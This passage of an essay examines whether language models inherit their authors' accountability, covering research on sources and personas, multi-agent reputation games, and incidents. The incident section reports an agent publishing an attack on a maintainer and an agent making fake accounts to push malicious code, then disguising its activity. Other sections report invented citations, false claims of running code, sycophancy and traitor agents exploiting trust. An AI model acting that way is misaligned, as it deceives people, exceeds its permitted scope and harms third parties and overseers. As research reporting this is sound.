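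Moore's paradox shows this commitment. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because the speaker vouches for a belief and then denies having it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on such sentences. The models mostly recognised that something was wrong, even when the wording changed. When the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adding her own comment, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or by 53 when the models reasoned before answering.

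The models had therefore learned more than a list of odd sentences. But when Zheng and colleagues asked each model which sentences it could say in various situations and, separately, which situations a speaker of each sentence might be in, the answers were inconsistent. Many models' written reasoning contained a remembered rule about the paradox, often with Moore's name, instead of an attempt to work out what the speaker believed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". The third step of the argument predicts this result, though a philosophy student might recall the rule too, and people can also give inconsistent answers.

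Whether a model can itself assert anything is disputed. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. First, the speaker's output must have the function of describing the world. They think tuning for correctness may give a model's output this function, but text prediction alone does not. Second, the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that this means listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

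Users can keep track of how accurate a chatbot is, and training on human ratings adjusts the model in response to such judgments. Butlin and Viebahn, however, see little reason to think that a bad reputation harms the model. They compare the model to a thermometer that recalibrates itself once enough people have pressed a button to report a wrong reading. These reports don't punish the thermometer, even though it responds to them.

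Williams and Bayne reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day only partly understands the rules of assertion, but she responds to correction and is learning to make assertions. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do something similar, since chatbots can often defend their statements and retract those that a user shows to be wrong.

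Other philosophers suggest that a company might speak through its chatbot, much as a father who sends his eight-year-old to buy flour is responsible for the request she makes. Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary chat nobody at the company chose or approved the particular sentence. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats the conversation as make-believe in which the user plays along with a fictional speaker. Cappelen and Dever expect that philosophers could find a less human-centred notion of assertion that fits machines.

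The dispute may not matter to someone who only wants information. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the objection that an airport announcement seems to be an assertion whether an employee or a computer makes it. Passengers learn the same thing from either. But if the announcement is wrong and they miss a flight, they will want somebody to answer for it, and they cannot tell from the wording whether anybody will.

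### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model might inherit more than careful phrasing if it learned to tell careful sources from careless ones. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with facts about famous people, replacing most of the people's names with random aliases. Separate statements linked aliases to names, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and each statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other never did.

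The researchers then trained the model on new tagged statements, without any questions. The model made more use of statements with the reliable tag, although nothing in this second stage rewarded it for doing so. The effect was small and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. In one test, the model learned better from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

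Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models group truthful authors by features they share, such as a formal style. They trained a model on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested it on unrelated questions of the same type. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. On another set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, while training on false ones lowered it to 31%.

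Both experiments used models that are now old and small. Later work used the web addresses that come with most training text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training. A model trained this way matched an ordinary one with a third less data. It answered 60.9% of commonsense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, was added to them, and 53.6% when the added address was that of the anonymous message board 4chan.

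When Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with random codes during training, the model did just as well on average. The gain in training therefore seems to come from knowing which documents belong together, and the model need not know in advance which sites are reliable. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full addresses sped up training, while explicit scores for a document's quality did not. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), the site's name and the rest of the address both contribute, probably because the name indicates format and quality and the rest indicates the topic.

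Models favour some kinds of source over others when they read conflicting claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about fictional people, products or places, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. Schuster and colleagues think that models learn these preferences from people's judgments of credibility in the training data. But every model favoured a social media user's table over a government agency's when the user's table was shown twice.

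When the claims are in the training data instead, their source seems to matter less. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. The documents' apparent credibility had little effect on whether the models adopted the claims, while consistency and direct repetition mattered more. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents labelling a claim as false came to treat it as true, and that the same happened with claims labelled as fiction.

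According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted even when the documents appeared to come from a debunked conspiracy website. One false claim was about the singer Ed Sheeran's running. Models trained on documents that denied this claim still predicted that he would easily beat someone who runs 100 metres in 12 seconds. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) proposes a module that edits the training updates so that the model learns such text within the right frame.

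These findings may be compatible. Krasheninnikov's tags perfectly predicted whether other training text would agree with a statement, so learning the tags helped the model predict that text. A warning attached to a single claim helps much less with predicting other text. A model could therefore learn how encyclopaedias differ from message boards without learning to discount each claim that an author disowns. An author who mentions a rumour and calls it false protects her reputation, but the model may still learn the rumour from her text.

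### How an author's character could carry over

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how a language model might learn more than phrasing and facts. In their account, predicting what people write next requires a model of what those people are like, so a language model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users mostly deal with.

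Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the answer it contains. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, because people who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because the answer then fits a programmer who does what a customer asks rather than one who sabotages the work.

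Marks and colleagues also cite other researchers who found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters and places it near helpful human professionals. This direction existed before later training.

This suggests that a model which draws on conscientious surveyors might pick up their habit of checking as well as their way of writing reports. But a model can also produce the words that go with a habit it cannot perform. Marks and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It had no laptop, but a careful programmer might well report having tested code on one.

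Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. They attribute some unhuman mistakes, such as treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9, to the model's limited ability to play the character. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute.

### An invented citation

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether her builder can reuse old slates. The chatbot replies that he usually can, and cites an article that does not exist, "Harding and Lowe (2014)", with the name of a journal, a volume and pages 112–119.

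In a scholar's work, the names in that reference would identify who made the claim, and the page numbers would let a critic look it up. A scholar who invented them would risk her career, so she normally checks the journal before citing it. Her text includes the page numbers but no record of that check, and a model trained to predict the text learns only from what is on the page.

The format of a reference is also much easier to learn than the facts in it, because references appear throughout academic writing, while a particular article on slates may appear only a handful of times. When the model has not learned a suitable article, it may still assign a higher probability to a plausible surname than to words saying it has no article to cite.

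The truthful-persona experiments don't measure how often this happens, because Joshi and colleagues studied only falsehoods that people had put into the training data and excluded ones that models make up. The persona selection model doesn't clearly predict the result either. A model imitating an honest scholar could decline to invent a source because the scholar would, or it could invent one because scholars nearly always have a source to give.

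A false reference can do more harm than an unsupported guess, because it suggests that somebody checked the claim. It might also mislead other models. All the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured claims with a named source over claims without one, even though every source was invented.

If the customer's surveyor copies the reference into his own report, he vouches for it. In *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, Milco calls passing on such text unchecked "commitment laundering", because it looks as though someone vouches for claims that nobody has examined. The surveyor can avoid this by looking up the article, and so can a chatbot with a search tool.

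### Anonymous authors and later training

Much of the text on the web is anonymous or pseudonymous, so its authors had little to lose outside the site. This weakens the first step of the argument somewhat, but a lasting pseudonym can still give people a reputation to protect, as with online comments. Gao and colleagues found that putting Wikipedia's web address before a model's output made toxic text less likely, and most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms. But those editors also correct one another, which may explain the care in an article better than its authors' concern for their reputations.

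Developers also choose what goes into the training data. Gao and colleagues used a collection that a quality filter had reduced, and about 2% of its sites supplied 65% of the documents. The proportion of anonymous writing on the web is therefore a poor estimate of the proportion in a given model's training data.

Another objection is that later training may matter more than authors' habits. Developers can reward or discourage hedging, and Butlin and Viebahn argue that tuning, rather than text prediction, gives a model's output the function of being accurate. But later training may partly draw out what the model already learned from text. Joshi and colleagues got as much improvement from training on a fifth of their examples as on four fifths, which is easier to explain if the model already had some grasp of truthful writing.

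Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, who added descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the text that models were trained to predict. The finished assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse, so later training had not erased the influence of the earlier text. However, the study varied only how the text portrayed AI, not how much its writers had at stake.

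None of these experiments isolates the effect of authors' accountability. To do so, researchers could train one model on text written by people who had to answer for it and another on text written by people who did not, matching the two sets of text for topic, style and accuracy. They could then compare how often each model invented sources or insulted people, before and after later training. Because accountability is supposed to improve accuracy, matching for accuracy would remove part of the effect, so they would also need a comparison without that matching.

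It is also unclear how long borrowed accountability would last as models write more of the text that later models learn from. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, argues that generated text is already weakening the norms that tie words to an author. If people check and sign generated text, it may be as careful as their own writing, but if they publish it unread, later models will learn from text that sounds cautious although nobody checked it.

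## Experiments that give AI agents memory and reputations

A model shows whatever care it learned from the people who wrote its training text, whether or not anyone keeps a record of what it does. Researchers have also tried supplying such a record. They have language models play games that economists use to study people, show them what other players did in earlier rounds, and measure whether the models cooperate more.

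### Old partners, strangers and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six agents in four games. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two setups, with and without written reasoning. In each prompt, the researchers told the agent to maximise its own points and called the moves A0 and A1 so that models would not recognise a famous game by its vocabulary. Gemini still recognised the prisoner's dilemma from the numbers at least once.

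The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs used earlier, and the public goods game had three players and a multiplier of 1.5. In the trust game, an investor chose whether to hand over more money while a trustee chose whether to share the proceeds. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, both sellers received the lower price, with 2 points added for the seller who named it and 2 deducted for the other. Each seller therefore had an incentive to name a price just below the other's.

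Agents played each game once, repeatedly with the same partner, or repeatedly with a new partner every round. In the repeated versions, they could see the last three rounds, and δ was 0.8, well above the minimum for cooperation. Agents with changing partners got either a simple record of their current partner's past rounds or a fuller one that also covered that partner's earlier partners and the players those partners had met. Two other versions used a mediator or a contract instead of memory.

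The table shows the results on a scale from 0 (everybody defects) to 1 (everybody cooperates). The averages are as published, and the figures for each game are the published payoffs converted to the same scale.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Played once | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Same partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
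| New partners, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| New partners, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The newer agents defected almost every time when they played just once. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates their move to it. A well-designed mediator cooperates if every player has delegated and defects otherwise, so nobody can exploit a player for delegating. A contract attaches payments to moves. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points, then cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The agents proposed and voted on these arrangements themselves, and one good proposal was often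 enough for everybody.

Contracts did best, but the software collected every payment automatically, whereas the judge in the model of medieval trade could only record who had refused to pay. A company whose agent signs a contract with a stranger's agent would need a court or a deposit to be sure of being paid.

Reputation among strangers did much worse than a lasting partnership, and in the traveller's dilemma it did no better than playing once. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with the human trust experiment by Dufwenberg and others, but the comparison is poor because people in the indirect version of that experiment had no record of their partners.

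Surprisingly, the agents also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with a partner who had no history. Nowak and Sigmund's discriminators, by comparison, help good and unknown partners alike. The agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected.

Timing may explain part of this. Partners lack a history only in the first round, before anyone has defected. By the fourth round, a partner who has just cooperated may have defected twice earlier. The agent's own record may also contain defections by then, which give the partner a reason to defect. The comparison does not control for these differences, so it can't show that cooperating made a partner less welcome.

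The agents' written reasoning suggests another cause. GPT-5.2 classified this reasoning and detected uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation, but no desire to repay good conduct. If newcomers who joined later were treated just as favorably, an agent could do better by abandoning a good reputation than by keeping it. Easily replaced pseudonyms would then do even more damage than in Friedman and Resnick's model, where newcomers must accept worse treatment at first.

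A longer expected future did not help either. With the simple record, the average score in the prisoner's dilemma was 0.54 when δ was 0.7, 0.41 when it was 0.8 and 0.32 when it was 0.9. With the fuller record, scores showed no steady trend. These results do not refute the theory, which allows cooperation at all three values but does not predict how much. They do suggest that the agents were not weighing future rounds as the formula assumes. Each figure comes from only three repetitions.

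### When a longer record makes things worse

Software can easily give agents a memory longer than three rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from 0 to 80, using the same four games and seven models with downloadable weights. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt included an instruction to maximise their long-run total and gave the chance of another round as 99%.

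With no history, the seven models cooperated in 3% to 82% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When they could see one past round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time.

More memory often reduced cooperation. When the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, fell from 92.1% to 20.6%. It cooperated 85% of the time with three visible rounds but only 36% with five, so the cause can't simply be a prompt too long for the model to handle.

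The 18 cases differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 93% to 7% in the trust game, while Mistral-7B fell only from 38% to 35%. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost always at every length from one round up. A model could also be steady in one game and collapse in another, as GPT-OSS-120B did.

Liu and colleagues think old defections cause the damage, much as they did among Ma's students. With 80 rounds visible, a defection stays in the prompt along with every act of retaliation that followed.

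To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, the researchers kept 80 rounds on the screen in the trust game but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table compares this altered record with the ordinary 80-round record and with a record of only two real rounds.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds and 78 invented | 2 real rounds only |
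|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2% | 88% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 84% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 45% | 38% |

A long record therefore isn't harmful in itself, since all five models cooperated more with 78 good rounds added than with two rounds alone. It is unclear from this test whether the models judged their partner trustworthy or just continued whatever pattern filled most of the prompt, as a text predictor might. Adding invented good rounds is also no remedy, because an agent that believes them will trust a partner who has been cheating it for weeks.

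A second experiment tested whether a model's style of reasoning affects how much it cooperates. Liu and colleagues collected reasoning from the public goods game, kept the passages about long-term gains, and trained Mistral-7B on them. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, although the training included neither game. At some other memory lengths in the traveller's dilemma, up to a quarter of the runs still collapsed into defection.

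The training clearly changed Mistral's behaviour, and the change carried over to new games, but it is less clear what Mistral learned. The researchers chose passages by their language and not by the final move, yet 98% of the chosen passages ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned to look ahead, or just to cooperate. Testing it against a partner that always defects would show which. Games against copies of itself can't, because a model that cooperated with everybody would do just as well in them.

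The third test asked the models for a move without any written reasoning. With 80 visible rounds of the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. In the traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 85% of the time without reasoning and 8% with it. These were the games in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most. Gemma cooperated less without reasoning, in 0.1% of trust-game rounds compared with 9.5% with it. Reasoning often deepened the decline in cooperation, perhaps because it let the model list old grievances, but removing it did not reliably produce cooperation.

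Forgetting also puts an agent at a disadvantage when its partner remembers more. In another set of trust games, copies of Llama-4-Scout that could see two rounds played copies that could see 80. The copies with the shorter memory cooperated 32% of the time, and their partners cooperated 4% of the time. A short memory made an agent more forgiving, but its partner mostly took advantage of that.

### Gossip between agents

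Reputation among strangers worked far better in an experiment where the agents described one another in words. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a donation game in which no two met twice. After each turn, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to condemnation. Later donors could read all the messages before deciding whether to help. The researchers instructed every agent in its prompt to pursue its own long-term interest.

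Without gossip, six of the eight models tested never helped anyone. With it, all eight cooperated at least 60% of the time, and five of them at least 94%. Gossip also improved results in an investment game and a simulated market.

The agents without gossip knew nothing about one another, so this comparison measures the value of having any reputation system, but doesn't show that gossip works better than an accurate record. The games were also very short. The published scores imply that each agent acted as donor only four times, which leaves little time for the kind of decline that appeared over 500 rounds.

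Zhu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the words in a further test, which replaced the messages with a 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two digits. When the prompt explained that 1 was good and 0 was bad, several models still cooperated less than they did with gossip. A sentence can explain what the donor did and why it was wrong, which may help agents settle on a shared standard. The human donors in Milinski's gossip experiment, by contrast, learned less from a comment than from the record.

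The agents also responded to incentives more or less as theory predicts. When they knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip, while some chat models kept cooperating. When the prompt gave more weight to future rewards, cooperation generally rose, especially among reasoning models.

Gossip gives agents a chance to lie, so the researchers added two attackers who praised each other, falsely accused everyone else and never helped. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. They compared the messages with their own experience and gradually stopped helping the pair. That defence depends on agents meeting the attackers often enough to learn what they are like, and in a large market most agents would have only the messages.

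### Why the same remedy works in one game and fails in another

Agents mostly defected in *CoopEval*, where they had an accurate record of strangers' conduct, but mostly cooperated in the gossip study, where they had only hearsay. Some of the difference probably comes from which models played together. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues mixed different models, including some that defected in the first round. They point out that when partners keep changing, a few such players can undermine cooperation across the whole group, because victims who retaliate then have defections on their own records. In the main gossip experiments, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, so if one chose to cooperate, the others probably would too.

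The record in *CoopEval* was a list of moves and points, and each agent had to decide for itself what counted as bad behaviour, whereas gossip messages included a verdict. A shared verdict probably makes agents less likely to punish one another for punishing.

The gossip agents also had more help from their instructions. Their software made them reflect on their experience after each round and could also give them strategies that would sustain cooperation. Removing either aid hurt some of the weaker models, though Zhu and colleagues do not think the aids were the main causes of cooperation.

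*The Memory Curse* differs from both in that its players never changed partners. Its games were long enough for early mistakes to spread over hundreds of rounds. *CoopEval* found that cooperation with a regular partner hardly depended on whether agents could see two, three or four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. This is compatible with the collapse of cooperation in *The Memory Curse*, because most models there were also steady in the prisoner's dilemma, and even GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less mainly when it could see more than three rounds.

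Nobody has varied these features one at a time with the same models, so how much each contributes is unknown. Researchers could next give the mixed group from *CoopEval* the gossip messages, and then give the gossip agents a plain list of moves.

### Reputations that do not fit the agent

An agent can also get a reputation that has little to do with its character. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five agents played 50 games of Avalon, in which three loyal players try to complete missions while two traitors secretly sabotage them. The software assigned roles at random for each game and revealed them at the end. Each agent then wrote notes on the others that it could read in later games.

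By game 20, the notes contained 76 favourable words about the agent Alice and 29 about Eve. Over the next 30 games, the two best-regarded players joined 46% more of the approved teams than the two worst-regarded. The gap was 38%, not counting the times when leaders picked themselves.

All five agents were copies of GPT-5.1. Since the roles were random, Alice's loyalty in one game also did not predict her loyalty in the next. In the notes, players were mostly described as "straightforward" when they had been loyal. Bob was described this way 27 times as a loyal player and never as a traitor. Alice may therefore have gained her good reputation by being loyal more often in the early games, or the model may have favoured her name, which never changed. Some agents noticed that reputations could mislead them. In game 35, Bob warned the others that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted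 player had become a traitor.

Ellawela also found signs that more reasoning helped traitors exploit trust. With a medium or high reasoning budget, traitors let early missions succeed before sabotaging a later one in 9 of 12 games. At the low setting they did this in none of 6 games, but in 27 of 76 other games at that setting, so the true difference is probably smaller than it looks. Deception is part of the traitor's role in Avalon, and agents with honest work to do might behave differently. Still, these traitors used good conduct as Kreps and his colleagues described, to build trust that they could exploit later.

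In other work, reputation only indicates which agents know the answer. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, gave each of six agents one passage and asked them all the same question. Only two of the passages were useful. Each agent then consulted another agent's answer and revised its own, three times. A statistical program chose which agent each one consulted and learned from how closely the revised answers matched the correct one.

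After 40 questions, some groups kept the program's records and others started afresh. On the next 40, keeping the records led agents to consult another well-informed agent about 5 percentage points more often with one model and 4 points more often with another. The accuracy of the final answers changed by −1.3 and +0.2 points out of 100, and neither change was statistically significant. A large gain would have been surprising, because the records changed only about one consultation in twenty, and an agent that reads a better answer might not adopt it.

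Chu and colleagues then tried a third model and moved the useful passages to different agents, so that the old records pointed to the wrong ones. This is much like putting a new model version behind an old name. The effect of keeping records on accuracy appeared to be 1.4 points worse when the passages moved than when they stayed put, but the margin of error ran from 3.5 points worse to 0.7 points better. None of these agents had anything to gain by giving a bad answer, so the study tests whether reputation informs other agents, but not whether it discourages bad behavior.

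### Points in a prompt

In all the games that do test discipline, the stakes are numbers in a prompt. An agent pursues points because it is instructed to, and losing them has no consequences for it afterwards. The experiments therefore measure how well a model works out what a self-interested player would do, and whether it then does it. An office assistant instructed to satisfy customers might behave quite differently with the same δ and q.

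Apart from Mistral's extra training, the models' weights also stayed the same throughout, so being shunned had no effect on an agent after the software cleared the history. By contrast, a roofer who loses half his customers may be more careful for the rest of his life.

Developers have already replaced the commercial models in these tests, and newer models could be more or less cooperative. Reasoning made agents more responsive to incentives in the gossip study, less forgiving in much of *The Memory Curse*, and apparently more patient as traitors in Avalon. A stronger model might cooperate more where a good reputation brings benefits and also be better at noticing when those benefits have stopped.

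Users' choices could favor some models over others even if the models never learn from a game. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switch to whichever model earns the most points. When agents kept the same partner, this switching raised the average score from 0.59 to 0.99, because models that spoiled cooperation earned less and lost their users. When agents played only once, it lowered the score from 0.07 to 0.02, because defectors earned more. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation among strangers, because it requires each model's score against each of the others, and games in which partners change every round do not produce those scores.

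## Incidents and lawsuits that show who bears the blame

A language model loses nothing lasting when other agents shun it in a game, but somebody may lose money or a job when a chatbot misleads a passenger or an AI agent attacks a programmer in public. The table lists five cases in which people blamed an AI system or the company behind it.

| What happened | Name that took the blame | Who paid or changed something | What changed |
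|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022: a chatbot gave a passenger the wrong refund rule | Air Canada | Air Canada, the deployer | It paid C$812.02 and noted the error so that it could update the chatbot |
| Apr 2025: an update made ChatGPT flatter its users | ChatGPT and OpenAI | OpenAI, the developer | It withdrew the update and revised its release checks |
| Feb 2026: an agent published an attack on a software maintainer | "MJ Rathbun", the agent's account name | Nobody known by name | The account went quiet |
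| Jul 2026: an agent in a security test made fake accounts to push malicious code | Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, and Anthropic | The institute tightened its tests; Anthropic investigated and slowed some training |
| Oct 2026: eight US states sued over ChatGPT's safety | OpenAI | Nobody yet | The suits are undecided |

Cases like these become known because they are public and dramatic. A passenger who never learns that a chatbot misled them doesn't sue, and companies settle many complaints privately. The cases can show who can be blamed, but not how often no one is held accountable for a harm.

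### A chatbot's wrong answer

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not accept claims after travel, as stated on a page the chatbot linked to. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling.

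Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and people often repeat that reading as if the airline had said it. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site.

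Nobody blamed the chatbot's developer, and the ruling never names it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

The award itself was a weak deterrent. Of the C$812.02, C$650.88 was the extra fare that Moffatt should not have paid, and the other C$161.14 was interest and fees. Suppose a company earns C$650.88 from each customer it misleads and pays C$812.02 to each one who wins a ruling. It would profit from leaving the error in place unless more than 80% of the misled customers won, and few people would go to a tribunal over such a sum. Bad publicity probably worried the airline more.

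### An update that users had liked

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and encouraging someone who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI traced the flattery partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Trials with a small share of users had suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

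Users had therefore helped cause the fault with their ratings before their complaints ended it. Someone who rates a single reply sees only a pleasant answer, but the pattern became obvious when people compared screenshots. Customers can also push a developer toward the wrong decision. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people missed the older model's warmth that the company quickly restored that model for paying users.

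Lawsuits can address harms that most customers never see. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. The timing suggests that the suit had some effect, though OpenAI was already under pressure over young users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model Raine had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026, but this did not end the case because the defendant is the company.

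Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Because much of the dispute is over what OpenAI told the public, a court can decide it without asking whether a model can do wrong.

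### An attack from an agent with no known owner

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a model work unattended for days. The account then published an 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had followed a link straight to its post. The attack hurt his reputation with some readers, and he, unlike the agent, had a reputation to lose.

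The operator eventually came forward anonymously, described the project as a social experiment, and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. By this account, the operator had responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". Shambaugh says the agent kept running for six days after the attack. It had also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything it did, and no single developer took the blame.

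404 Media warned early on that nobody could tell whether the account was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. His evidence includes 59 hours of unbroken activity, with the attack coming eight hours in. In all three scenarios, a person could have prevented the post, but nobody could hold that person accountable.

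The technology site Ars Technica published a second falsehood about Shambaugh when it covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* describes how the site retracted the article and its reporter apologised publicly and then lost his job. An AI system had written the false words in both cases, but only the article had a named person responsible for it. Shambaugh regards the Ars Technica case as an example of reputation working properly, because the site's readers knew whom to be unhappy with.

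### Fake accounts in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it set seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network and ran it 122 times. In 10 runs, models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

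In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The agent used its extra names mainly to fake support, much as dishonest sellers buy reviews, and not to escape a bad record. One agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. Because one agent had several names and several agents shared a name, the maintainer would have learned almost nothing from a rating on any of those accounts. A person protected the project by looking at the code.

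Axios named the developers in its headline, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI accepted part of the responsibility, since it had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It has since tightened control of internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop a test while it runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes the missing safeguards, but calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

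AISI and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, removed what the agent had left there. The removal protected other users but also took evidence out of public view. Shambaugh, by contrast, had asked GitHub to keep the Rathbun account as a record.

Holding someone accountable usually starts with asking them to explain themselves. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how closely a model's answers match its actions. They replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more they inserted, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling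 it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This also limits what external memory can do. The model had the relevant facts in the text it was working from and could state their implications correctly, but they changed its conduct far less than its answers. The researchers caution that people would more often put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might have more effect.

### Whom people blame in surveys

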